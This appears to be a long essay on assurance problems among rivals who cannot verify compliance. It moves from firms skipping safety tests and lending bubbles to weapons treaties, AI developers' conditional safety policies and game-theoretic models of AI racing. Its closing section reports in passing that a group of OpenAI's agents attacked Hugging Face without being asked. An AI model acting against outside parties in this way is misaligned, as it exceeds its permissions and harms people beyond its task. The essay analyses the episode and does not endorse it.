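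Harm to honest competitors matters especially when nobody can verify compliance, because a firm that breaks the standard may be harming one without knowing it. In the running example, let p be the probability that the rival complies. Skipping the tests gains the firm 2 − 3p on average. It also reduces a complying rival's payoff from 4 to −2, a loss of 6, so the expected loss to an honest rival is 6p. If the firm thinks its rival is 50% likely to comply, skipping the tests gains it 0.5 on average and imposes an expected loss of 3.

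Kavka gives no rule for weighing these amounts. If the firm gave an honest rival's loss the same weight as its own gain, it could skip the tests only if it were less than 22% sure that the rival was complying, because its expected gain, 2 − 3p, equals the rival's expected loss, 6p, when p is two ninths. If it considered only its own interest, it could skip them whenever it was less than 67% sure. Counting customers' interests as well would lower the 22% threshold further.

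Kavka also points out that a firm that breaks a rule defensively becomes a free-rider on the firms that still keep it. Those firms may then break it too, until the practice collapses. He concludes that prominent companies have a special responsibility to comply, because others are more likely to copy them.

Kavka's restrictions still permit some violations. He cites an American executive's account that Italian companies reported 30% to 70% less than their true profits, and that the tax authorities treated the reported figure as a starting point for negotiation. A bank subsidiary whose manager reported its profits honestly paid more than its fair share of tax. Kavka admires the manager's honesty but denies that morality required it.

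Hughes argues that businesses must obey laws that directly define rights to use money and other resources, even if they fail as a result. These seem to include most tax laws. He thinks fairness or self-preservation may justify breaking some other laws. A law requiring toxicity tests helps to enforce a duty not to poison people, which exists even without the law. In such cases, Hughes says, the weight of the underlying duty determines whether anyone may break the law.

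### The chairman's defence

Many people blamed the 2008 financial crisis on careless bank lending, and critics in Ireland faulted Allied Irish Banks for lending too much to property developers. In 2015 its former chairman, Dermot Gleeson, told a parliamentary inquiry that no bank could stop a bubble. He said that stopping lending would have damaged his bank at the time, though less than the crash did, and that competitors would have welcomed its customers within a week because "the competition was so fierce". Silver and Garofalo, who quote the testimony, note that Gleeson was not quite admitting wrongdoing or asking to be excused.

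Gleeson testified that restraint would have hurt the bank, which is the kind of claim the excuse requires. But he concedes that the crash hurt it more, so lending did not in fact protect its vital interests. He could reply that a reasonable banker would not have foreseen the crash, and he does say that the bank lacked the insight to stop. That might be a good excuse, but it appeals to ignorance, like Jill's, and a bank that saw no danger in its loans would have had little need of competitive pressure to offer them. Gleeson also considers only a complete halt to lending. To show that the lending was necessary, he would have to explain why the bank could not have lent less to developers or asked them for more security.

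His other claim is that restraint would have changed nothing, because rivals would have made the loans instead. This claim doesn't depend on any danger to the bank, since a bank that could safely have given up property lending could make it too. It also points towards a justification, because if the same developers would have borrowed the same sums elsewhere, the bank's loans made the bubble no worse, and there may have been no wrong to excuse. Similarly, the philosopher Kurt Baier, whom Green quotes, saw no reason to make the sacrifice of refraining if its only purpose was to avoid bad consequences that other people would cause anyway.

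We need evidence to know how many of the bank's risky loans its rivals would have made instead. If the bank had refused 100 risky loans and its rivals had made 90 of them, its restraint would have prevented 10. Even if rivals would have replaced every loan, the argument is flawed because every bank could use it to excuse lending that made no difference on its own, although the banks together would have financed the bubble.

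Green considers both the immediate effects of an act and what would happen if people publicly accepted it as a rule. His five conditions for justifying an act include whether refraining would cause the actor unavoidable harm, whether the act would encourage others to behave badly, and whether refusing to take part would lead to something worse. He acknowledges that the last of these has a terrible history as an argument. Members of the Jewish councils in German-occupied areas often argued that their cooperation prevented greater suffering. Green thinks their reasoning was valid, but events usually proved its factual premise false.

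The chemical firm would need different evidence for each of Gleeson's claims. It can say that testing is dangerous if it seriously doubts its rival, but it can say that testing is useless only if it is nearly certain that the rival is cheating. A firm that sees a 50% chance that its rival is testing can honestly make only the first claim, because if it skips the tests, there is an even chance that its compound will be the only untested one on the market.

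### Is insolvency like death?

Hobbes's exemption is easiest to accept for someone who would otherwise die. Criminal law has a similar excuse, duress, for people who commit crimes because someone has threatened them. Rich (2018), in *Can Corporations Experience Duress?*, argues that a company can act from the fear that duress requires, since its members' fears can together form a group fear. But Rich thinks the law should seldom excuse a company for this reason. Individual members can still act for themselves, so unless the fear is widespread, some of them may be able to resist. The state also gives companies the right to exist and certain privileges, so it can fairly hold them to a higher standard than people, who have natural frailties.

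Rich's main example is IG Farben, a German chemical company that used slave labour from concentration camps. Its directors said at their trial after the Second World War that they had feared Nazi officials would harm them and their families if they refused to cooperate. The court accepted this defence for most of the charges, but not for the decision to build a factory next to Auschwitz.

Those directors claimed to fear violence, while a firm with a late product fears losing its business. Rich also holds that duress excuses people whose terror overcomes their usual moral reasoning, but not someone who calmly decides that his own child matters more than thousands of strangers. A board that compares its confidence in its rival with a threshold is also deciding calmly. Silver and Garofalo's excuse does not require terror, because it concerns general insecurity rather than an immediate threat.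 On their account, the firm's excuse must depend on how much it stands to lose, which is usually less than a person loses by dying.

Even if insolvency were as bad as death, it would not excuse everything. Rich notes that duress typically does not excuse murder. Silver and Garofalo's two conditions require the violation to be necessary but don't limit the harm it may do, so taken literally they could excuse a firm that had to poison a thousand customers to survive. The conditions need a limit like Kavka's fourth restriction. Competition might then still excuse breaking a rule on packaging waste, but it would rarely excuse skipping tests that prevent poisonings.

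### What if the firm fought the rule?

Heath argues that a firm can use competition as an excuse only if it had already lobbied for a system that would have prevented it from acting wrongly. One of his cases is the American pulp and paper industry around 2009. Mills already burned black liquor, a carbon-rich by-product of making pulp, as fuel. The Nation's *Pulp Nonfiction* describes how adding diesel to it qualified the mixture for a tax credit, which rewarded mills for burning fossil fuel. Black liquor had been cost-effective without a subsidy, but a mill that refused the credit would have had to compete with mills that took it. On Heath's view, a mill that took the credit should at least have pressed the government to close the loophole.

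Silver and Garofalo agree that firms in such industries usually have a duty to lobby, since lobbying rarely costs enough to put them at a disadvantage. Some firms do lobby for rules that bind them. In *Corporate Lobbying for Environmental Protection* (2017), Grey reports that DuPont, the leading ozone polluter of the 1980s, lobbied for a complete ban on its own product, and that Europe's six largest oil and gas companies lobbied for a global carbon price in 2015. Grey argues that such firms hope to take market share from their rivals. Lobbying for a standard is therefore weak evidence that a firm sincerely accepts it, though a rule that a firm supports for selfish reasons can still give everyone assurance.

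A firm that lobbied against the rule has a much weaker excuse. Suppose it helped defeat a bill that would have sent inspectors into both firms' laboratories, then says it skipped its tests because it could not be sure its rival would run its own. The firm is partly responsible for that uncertainty, and its lobbying makes it reasonable again to infer that it was indifferent to its customers.

The firm might answer that the bill was bad, perhaps because its rival had written it. That would be fair if the firm had supported a better bill. It might also answer that the bill would have failed anyway, but this repeats Gleeson's second claim, and the firm would need evidence for it. Silver and Garofalo raise a harder case, in which a firm captures a regulator because it expects a rival to do so first. If competition excused that too, a firm could corrupt the regulator to protect itself and then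 use the lack of reliable inspections of its rival as an excuse for breaking the standard.

### When should the market change?

Excusing a firm does not help the people it has harmed. Silver and Garofalo therefore argue that if competition often excuses serious wrongs by firms, society should reconsider the competitive market itself. If competition is too valuable to abandon, society may owe something to the people who suffer from it. If its benefits do not justify the harm, there is a case for public ownership or a controlled monopoly, which could not use competition as an excuse.

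Toxicity tests probably require neither. Firms could keep competing on price and quality while a public laboratory tested every new compound at the maker's expense. No firm could then gain time by skipping the tests, and a firm that bribed the laboratory could not claim it was only protecting itself from a rival that might have skipped them.

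## What can stand in for direct verification?

If a public laboratory tested every new compound, each firm would learn what it needs to know about the other. Without one, the firms may still get assurance from other sources, for example from the prospect of meeting again or from money that a cheat would lose. Each substitute works by changing what the firms believe, what they stand to gain or lose, or which of them has to move first.

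### Retaliation after a delay

Repeated dealings can lead even a firm whose T is 6 to comply, as long as breaches are eventually discovered. Suppose the firms bring out a new compound every period, and each complies until it learns of a breach and then defects forever. A breach is discovered L periods after it begins. A payoff one period away is worth a fraction d of the same payoff today, either because the firms are impatient or because they might stop competing.

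A firm that complies gets R in every period. A firm that cheats gets T for L periods and P from then on, which averages (1 − d^L)T + d^L P once later periods have their lower weight. Complying is at least as good when

d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 6, R = 4 and P = 0, the right-hand side is one third. Cooperation then survives a delay of up to ten periods if d is 0.9, but only up to four if d is 0.8. If d is just the chance that the firms will meet again, a value of 0.9 means they will meet ten times on average, so they can tolerate a delay as long as their expected relationship.

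This assumes that a firm always retaliates when it discovers a breach. In *Playing Against the Machine*, players carried out only half of their threats to punish. If the rival has only an even chance of ever retaliating, the longest tolerable delay at d = 0.9 falls from ten periods to three.

A firm whose T is 3 would not cheat a complying rival, even without a threat to deter it. Delay in detection still matters to it, because a cheating rival can exploit it until the breach is discovered. Suppose its rival either defects in every period or complies until it learns of a breach. The table shows, for d = 0.9, how sure a firm must be that its rival is the complying type before following the same policy is better for it than defecting from the start.

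| Periods before a breach comes to light | Firm's T = 3 | Firm's T = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% |
| 5 | 23% | 35% |
| 10 | 39% | 93% |
| 20 | 56% | No threshold |
| Breach never comes to light | 67% | No threshold |

Even very late news helps a frightened firm. With a delay of ten periods, it loses an average of 1.3 instead of 2 to a constant defector, and its threshold falls from 67% to 39%. But the same delay leaves a greedy firm with almost no reason to comply.

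### Punishing the innocent

Retaliation is harder to organise when a firm can look guilty without having cheated. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that a member has secretly sold too much, or only that demand has fallen. Whenever the price drops below a certain level, the members compete hard for a while and then return to restraint. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand, and every member knows this. They still have to fight the price war, because if they excused low prices whenever they believed everyone had been honest, each member would have a reason to cheat.

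The quick check on a rival's product raises the same difficulty. It fails 10% of products whose makers ran the tests and 70% of those whose makers did not. Suppose both firms have a T of 6, d is 0.9, and both defect for a fixed number of periods whenever either product fails. Deterring cheating takes at least two periods of punishment. Even if both firms always run their tests, at least one product fails in 19% of the periods when they cooperate, so with two-period punishments they spend more than a quarter of their time punishing each other. Their average payoff falls from 4 to about 3. If they defected permanently after any failure, a false alarm would soon end cooperation, and the average would be about 1.5.

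A firm that accepts the standard should find such punishments uncomfortable. It has a reason to comply when its rival does, yet during a punishment it defects against a rival it believes to be honest. If defecting means skipping toxicity tests, a false alarm also puts customers at risk. The firms would do better to keep testing and retaliate another way, such as by cutting prices.

### When a race endangers both rivals

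In the firms' game, a breach harms customers and the rival but not the firm that commits it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead consider rivals who would all suffer from a disaster that any one of them might cause. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

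Each firm in their model chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits may happen at any time, and the risk may grow the further above the threshold the firm is. Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. The firms *race* if they develop at full speed and *pace* if they advance along the threshold.

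Suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 15%, and that safety advances at half speed. Two racing firms then see their profits grow by about 5% a year, and two pacing firms by 2.5%. To keep the example simple, let the yearly risk of disaster, λ, be the same at any distance above the threshold. (For a risk that grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.)

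| Yearly risk in the example | General condition | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | λ < (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| 2.5% to 10% | Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | λ > (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower limit is the extra growth that the firms get by racing together rather than pacing. If the risk is smaller than this, both firms earn more in a race, so even a threat to race forever after any breach cannot make them pace. In that case neither firm wants joint restraint, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. Only outsiders have reason to want restraint, and the model leaves out their losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that gave those losses any weight would pace more readily.

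The upper limit is the growth that a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races. Above it, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the limits, the firms face a game very like the assurance game. At a risk of 5%, if they discount future profits at 10% a year, pacing together is worth about 13 years of current profits to each firm, compared with 10 for racing together. But a firm that expects its rival to race does better to race too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, which is enough to keep it racing.

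Pacing is easiest to begin when the firms are level and close to the threshold. If one is ahead, it has to wait for the other to catch up. A leader far above the threshold prefers to keep its lead and accept the danger. Faster safety progress, a higher risk and greater patience all favour pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its technology. A firm can now race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds, and the rival never closes the gap because both then develop at full speed. Pacing fails at any delay if the risk is below the lower limit, and works at any delay if the risk is above the upper limit, because each firm then wants to pace whatever the other does. Between the limits, pacing works only if the delay is short enough, and rivals need openness most when the risk is just high enough to make restraint worthwhile. In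 the example, the longest delay that pacing can survive is about 4.7 years at a risk of 5%, but only about eleven months at a risk of 3%.

These results apply to two firms that know the risk and cannot affect the speed of safety research. If there were a third firm, two that were willing to slow down would also have to worry about the third. If one firm put the risk at 2% and the other at 5%, they would disagree about whether a race was bad for them. And a firm that could speed up safety research might prefer that to slowing down.

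### Can faster news do harm?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Racing to Ruin* that rivals should not always want to learn about each other sooner if a firm also doubts that its rival is rational. In this earlier model, a firm that stops developing can never resume, its rival learns of the stop after a random delay, and either firm might be the type that never stops. If the delay is long enough on average, racing forever can be an equilibrium even when both firms are known to be rational.

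The firms can both stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears. Faster news makes it safer to go first, but it also gives each firm more reason to ignore the agreed date and wait for confirmation that its rival has stopped, because the wait is shorter. In one of the paper's examples, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop, but disaster is so likely that even a small chance of cooperation is worth a gamble. If news takes three periods on average, the firms can stop on an agreed date. If it takes half a period, a firm does better by stopping first. If it takes one period, neither method works and the race continues until disaster.

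A delay that is harmless at the start of an agreement may also become dangerous later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development but keep acquiring computing power. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country could advance if it broke the agreement, so its rival has less time to respond and must spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, the time the trailing country would need to catch up falls from 12 months to less than 6 after two years. Monitoring costs more than it is worth after about 19 months, or after about 32 if it is half as expensive. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumes, but the mechanism is general. If two chemical firms built new factories during their year of tests, each could take the market more suddenly at the end of the year than at the start.

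### Starting small

Rivals who do not trust each other with something important could begin with something minor. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and a later book, Andrew Kydd developed a theory of how distrustful states might do this. Yoder and Haynes explain and test his model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020). In the model, two sides play a game twice, with different stakes each time. Each side is either benign, preferring joint cooperation to exploiting the other, or hostile, preferring the reverse.

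A cooperative first move is good evidence that a side is benign only if a hostile side would not make it. When the first round matters too little, a hostile side cooperates in order to exploit its partner in the second. When it matters too much, a benign side is afraid to cooperate. Sceptics in international relations doubt that there is usually a level of stakes that avoids both problems. Kydd argues that there always is, however little the two sides trust each other at first, and that less trust only calls for a smaller first step. With the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use to illustrate the model, and a one in three chance that the other side is benign, first-round cooperation is good evidence when the stakes are between two thirds and twice those of the second round.

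Kydd's conclusion does not hold for the two firms' payoffs. Suppose each firm is 25% sure that its rival is sincere (T is 3) rather than greedy (T is 6), and they plan to sell a minor compound before a major one. If the minor compound is worth half as much as the major one, even a greedy firm will test it properly, so that its rival will trust it when they reach the major one. If the two are worth the same, even a sincere firm will skip the tests on the first. The two kinds of firm behave differently only if the minor compound is worth between 75% and 80% as much as the major one. If each firm is less than about 22% sure that its rival is sincere, they behave the same whatever the minor compound is worth.

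The difference lies in how much an untrustworthy actor gains from being trusted. Kydd's central condition is that trustworthy actors must be willing to risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. In Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, a hostile side gains no more by exploiting a trusting partner than a benign side gains by cooperating with one. But a greedy firm can win 6 from a trusting rival, while a sincere firm can win only 4, so when trust is low the greedy firm will risk more to be trusted.

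Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, under conditions chosen to favour cooperation. As Kydd predicts, benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first had intermediate stakes. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, so cooperating at higher stakes was better evidence of being benign. However, when players began with a one in three chance of meeting a benign partner, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. A well-chosen first step helps, but it seems to leave people much more doubtful than the theory predicts.

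A gesture is convincing only if it costs a cheat more than it costs an honest firm. Giving away money in public fails this test, because a firm that plans to cheat expects more in return and could afford to give away more. A firm could instead sell the spare production capacity that it would need to serve its rival's customers. If it meant to share the market, it would lose little by the sale. The sale would also lower its T, so it would change the firm's payoffs as well as its rival's beliefs. But the firm might need that capacity to survive if its rival cheated.

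The firms could also divide a single obligation into steps. If they exchanged samples and results every month, a firm whose rival stopped testing would have wasted one month instead of twelve. This lowers the loss from complying alone, provided the results are hard to fake and no single step decides the outcome. If launching one month early is enough to win the market, a greedy firm will cooperate for eleven months and skip the last.

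### Agreements that bind only if others join

Nobody has to go first if no promise takes effect until everyone has made one. Fundraisers do this with an *assurance contract*, under which pledges are binding only if they reach a set total. Suppose six chemical firms draft an agreement to run the tests, and it takes effect only if all six sign. A firm that signs while another refuses is not bound, so it loses nothing. Once five have signed, the sixth can choose between joint compliance, worth 4, and joint defection, worth 0. Even a firm whose T is 6 would rather sign than refuse, because its refusal would release the others.

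However, a firm that expects another to refuse has no reason to sign, and even a tiny legal fee may deter it. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy called the *dominant assurance contract*, in which the organiser promises to pay everyone who signed if too few people sign. If the payment is 0.5, a firm that signs gets 0.5 instead of 0 when another firm refuses, and 4 instead of 0 when all the others sign. Signing is therefore its best choice whatever it expects the others to do. If all six firms reason this way, the agreement takes effect and the organiser pays nothing.

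Both contracts remove the risk of joining alone, but not the risk of performing alone. This matters less to a fundraiser, who can collect the money when it is pledged. But a firm that signs an agreement to run tests still has to run them, and one whose T is 6 will sign and then cheat. Gan cites Scott Barrett's view that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile both to take part and to comply. These contracts only make it worthwhile to take part. Unanimity also gives every firm a veto. But if the agreement needed only five signatures, a greedy firm would try to be the sixth, so that it could skip its tests while the others ran theirs.

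### Deposits

Firms can make compliance worthwhile by leaving a deposit with a third party that they forfeit if they are caught breaking the standard. If a breach is detected with probability q, a deposit of D reduces the average payoff from defecting by qD, whatever the rival does. Complying becomes the dominant choice once qD is more than 2, whether the firm's T is 3 or 6. The deposit must therefore be more than 4 if half of breaches are detected and more than 20 if one in ten is, and no deposit is large enough if breaches are never detected.

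Mistakes make deposits expensive for honest firms. Suppose a firm forfeits its deposit when its product fails the quick check. On average, a cheat loses 70% of the deposit and an honest firm loses 10%. The difference, 60% of the deposit, has to exceed 2, so the deposit must be more than 3.3. An honest firm should then expect to lose about 0.33 on each product. A larger deposit than necessary only increases this loss.

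Limited liability may protect owners from paying damages that a court awards after their company has failed. A deposit avoids this problem because the company has already handed over the money. But a small firm may be unable to lock away 20, and both firms have to trust whoever holds the money and decides when a firm has forfeited it. They should also be careful about where forfeited money goes, because a rival that receives it gains by having an honest firm found guilty.

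### Opening the laboratory first

Without waiting for an agreement, a firm can make itself easier to check by opening its laboratory and starting its tests where its rival can watch. In the running example, a firm that would otherwise face joint defection should take the risk of going first if it thinks the chance that its rival is sincere is greater than one in three. Going first changes both the order of moves and the rival's beliefs.

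Fudenberg and Koh similarly argue that firms can benefit by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, perhaps through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. In the example with a 3% risk of disaster, cutting the delay from two years to six months would make pacing possible. But both firms would have to reveal their progress, because a firm that did so alone would prove its own restraint without learning anything about its rival's.

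Openness can also put a firm at risk. Gan cites an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure a rival can threaten a state's security. A firm that opens its laboratory may likewise give away its formulas, and so lose more by complying alone. It can reduce this risk by showing only what its rival needs to know. For example, it could let an observer confirm that the tests are running without revealing what is in the compound.

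### What a weak authority can do

A fine large enough to make compliance dominant removes the need for any other assurance. An authority that detects few breaches or imposes small fines can still help a great deal, because any expected penalty lowers how confident a firm must be that its rival will comply. Let f be the average penalty a firm expects if it skips its tests. In the standing example, complying is the better choice when the chance that the rival complies is above (2 − f)/3. This threshold is 67% with no penalty, 33% with a penalty of 1, and zero with a penalty of 2. Once f is above 0.5, the threshold falls below one half and complying becomes risk dominant. In the global game described earlier, where each firm has slightly different information about the payoffs, that would be enough to move both firms from defecting to complying.

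Even a penalty that deters no cheats can stop fear of cheating from spreading among other firms. In the hypothetical trade with 15% cheats, nobody complied because the fragile firms had to be 90% sure that a rival would comply. An expected penalty of 1 lowers their threshold to 80%, which is less than the 85% of firms that are not cheats. Complying is now worthwhile for the fragile firms if the ordinary firms comply, and for the ordinary firms if the fragile firms do. The cheats go on cheating, since they gain 2 by it and expect to lose only 1. The authority has helped the other firms by reducing what they stand to lose if they are wrong about one another, though they still need some reason to expect that most will comply.

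The penalty works only if every firm knows that its rivals face it too and the authority can detect at least some breaches. Rivals in a state of nature would also have to set up the authority themselves, which *Assuring Cooperation* treats as a further assurance game. That difficulty is smaller if a modest penalty is enough. Suppose a planned inspectorate would impose an expected penalty of 2, but the firms see only an even chance that it will ever operate. Their expected penalty is then 1, which is enough to halve an ordinary firm's threshold before anyone knows whether the inspectorate will operate.

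## What have states and companies done when they could not check?

In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same, and he had no reliable way to find out whether it would. AI developers later faced a similar problem. Several agreed that dangerous models need strong safeguards, but they could not check what was happening inside one another's laboratories, and they reserved the right to do less if their rivals did.

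### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins for hostile use. They may still grow them for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines, so the same fermenter can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union sponsored the treaty, but it provided for no inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

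The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe a programme that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox.

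Outsiders saw very little of this. In 1979, anthrax killed more than sixty people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the American government to give up biological weapons, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. He could not investigate in the city until after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In 1994 he and his colleagues reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, which established that the anthrax had leaked from there.

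The larger secret lasted about as long. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued under the treaty. The Soviet state told most staff only what their jobs required and punished people who talked, which helped keep the programme secret for years when the earlier calculation about leaks would have it exposed almost at once. The lack of leaks was therefore weak evidence that the state was complying.

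It is harder to say whether greed or fear drove the programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991 and found no programme. If Soviet leaders shared his belief, inspections might have reassured them about the Americans as well as exposing their own programme. But a government that cheats only out of fear should want inspectors, and the Soviet Union had resisted inspections on its territory for decades, so its leaders behaved more like a firm whose T is 6 than one whose T is 3.

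The doubt continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 Russia agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but it never opened its military biological laboratories. From 1995 to 2001, the treaty's members tried to negotiate a system of inspections. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and would expose its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets. The treaty still had no inspectors fifty years after it came into force.

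### Was American restraint a mistake?

The Soviet Union went on to cheat on a vast scale, but Nixon's decision was a mistake only if lacking germ weapons left the United States worse off once its rival had them. In the payoff table, that loss is P − S, and Nixon thought it was close to zero. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that America would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Germs were also unpredictable in battle, and a cheap weapon that America had perfected would mostly have helped weaker countries. If P − S is zero or less, the confidence threshold is zero, and a country should comply even if it is certain that its rival will cheat.

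On this view, the American reason for giving up germ weapons was unconditional. Later events support this, since the United States did not restart its programme when Yeltsin admitted the Soviet one.

In the same announcement, Nixon promised that the United States would not use lethal chemical weapons first, but he kept the stockpile for retaliation. The United States began making new chemical weapons in 1987 and agreed to stop in 1990, when the Soviet Union agreed to stop too. The United States therefore had a reason to give up biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, but its reason to give up chemical weapons depended on the Soviet Union doing the same. It didn't trust the Soviet Union any more over biological weapons, but it thought it would lose less by giving them up unilaterally.

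The argument for restraint without a reciprocal commitment depended on having nuclear weapons, so a country without them could not simply adopt it. Even a country that is right to comply can be harmed by trusting its rival too much. A government that assumed the Soviet Union would honor its signature might have stocked too few vaccines. The sensible policy was to give up biological weapons and prepare for Soviet cheating.

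### What inspections can add

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their weapons stocks and factories. Inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague visit chemical plants and watch members destroy their weapons. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, although none ever has. By 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its declared weapons, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes. Most had belonged to Russia and the United States, and neither would have relied on the other's word that its weapons had been destroyed.

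Inspectors are much worse at finding what a member has not declared. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and within six months Britain accused it of using a nerve agent in Salisbury. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the organisation's investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for further chemical attacks.

Inspections explain only part of the difference between the two treaties. The chemical treaty came after the Cold War, when the two countries with the largest stockpiles wanted to disarm anyway, and thousands of tonnes of nerve gas are easier to find than a freezer of cultures. The Soviet case is also weak evidence of how often unverified promises fail. It is famous because insiders exposed the violation, and there would have been nothing to expose if the government had kept its word.

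### How AI developers made their promises conditional

AI developers made their first promises of this kind to the public rather than to one another. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards keep the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a sentence from the original policy that required Anthropic to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

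Even then, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Anthropic had to identify such a rival first, so it was still bound by its promise if it knew nothing about the others.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reversed the burden of proof. Anthropic separated what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It promises to delay development if necessary in two situations:

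- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then match or exceed their protections.

Neither situation covers a company that, like the two chemical firms, is in a close race with rivals it cannot check. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Evidence about every competitor is also hard to get, and small doubts about each one add up, as they did for the firm with five rivals.

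The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework kept the older burden of proof. OpenAI could relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. But it first had to confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge that it was relaxing its safeguards, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to stay more protective than the other developer. If every developer followed this last rule, none could start a race to the bottom.

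Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

| Policy | If the company knows nothing about its rivals | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | It keeps its safeguards or pauses | Evidence that a rival is dangerous and lacks equivalent safeguards |
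| Anthropic, February 2026 | It follows its own plan, without guaranteeing the industry-wide recommendations | Evidence that it has a clear lead, or that all leading rivals have contained the risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It keeps its safeguards | Confirmation that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Unclear | Whether other developers adopt similar protections |

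Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. A developer that paused while others went ahead would lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The first reason is a fear of falling behind and the second is a claim that restraint would achieve little, so they need different evidence, as did the two claims made by the former chairman of Allied Irish Banks. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. On the strict reading of Hobbes, a danger someone knew about when he made a promise does not release him from it, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A commenter in an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if Anthropic had always meant its commitment to depend on others making equivalent ones, the policy could have said so directly.

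The change still has some merit. A firm that makes a promise it expects to break gives its rivals false assurance, whereas Anthropic's new plan at least shows them what it intends to do alone. One of its recommendations would also become easier to follow as more developers joined. Anthropic thinks that the most capable models will need protection against theft by powerful states, but that developers under a credible common regime would not have to guard against one another.

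### Calls to slow down together

A promise that requires strong evidence about every rival has little effect until the rivals provide it. In July 2026, senior employees at several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global slowdown of automated AI development. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a way to verify restraint. He was worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked.

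Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, those countries' governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did. Amodei called this step the key to verifying any promise to slow down and compared it to placing supervisors inside banks. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a great idea and said OpenAI would follow.

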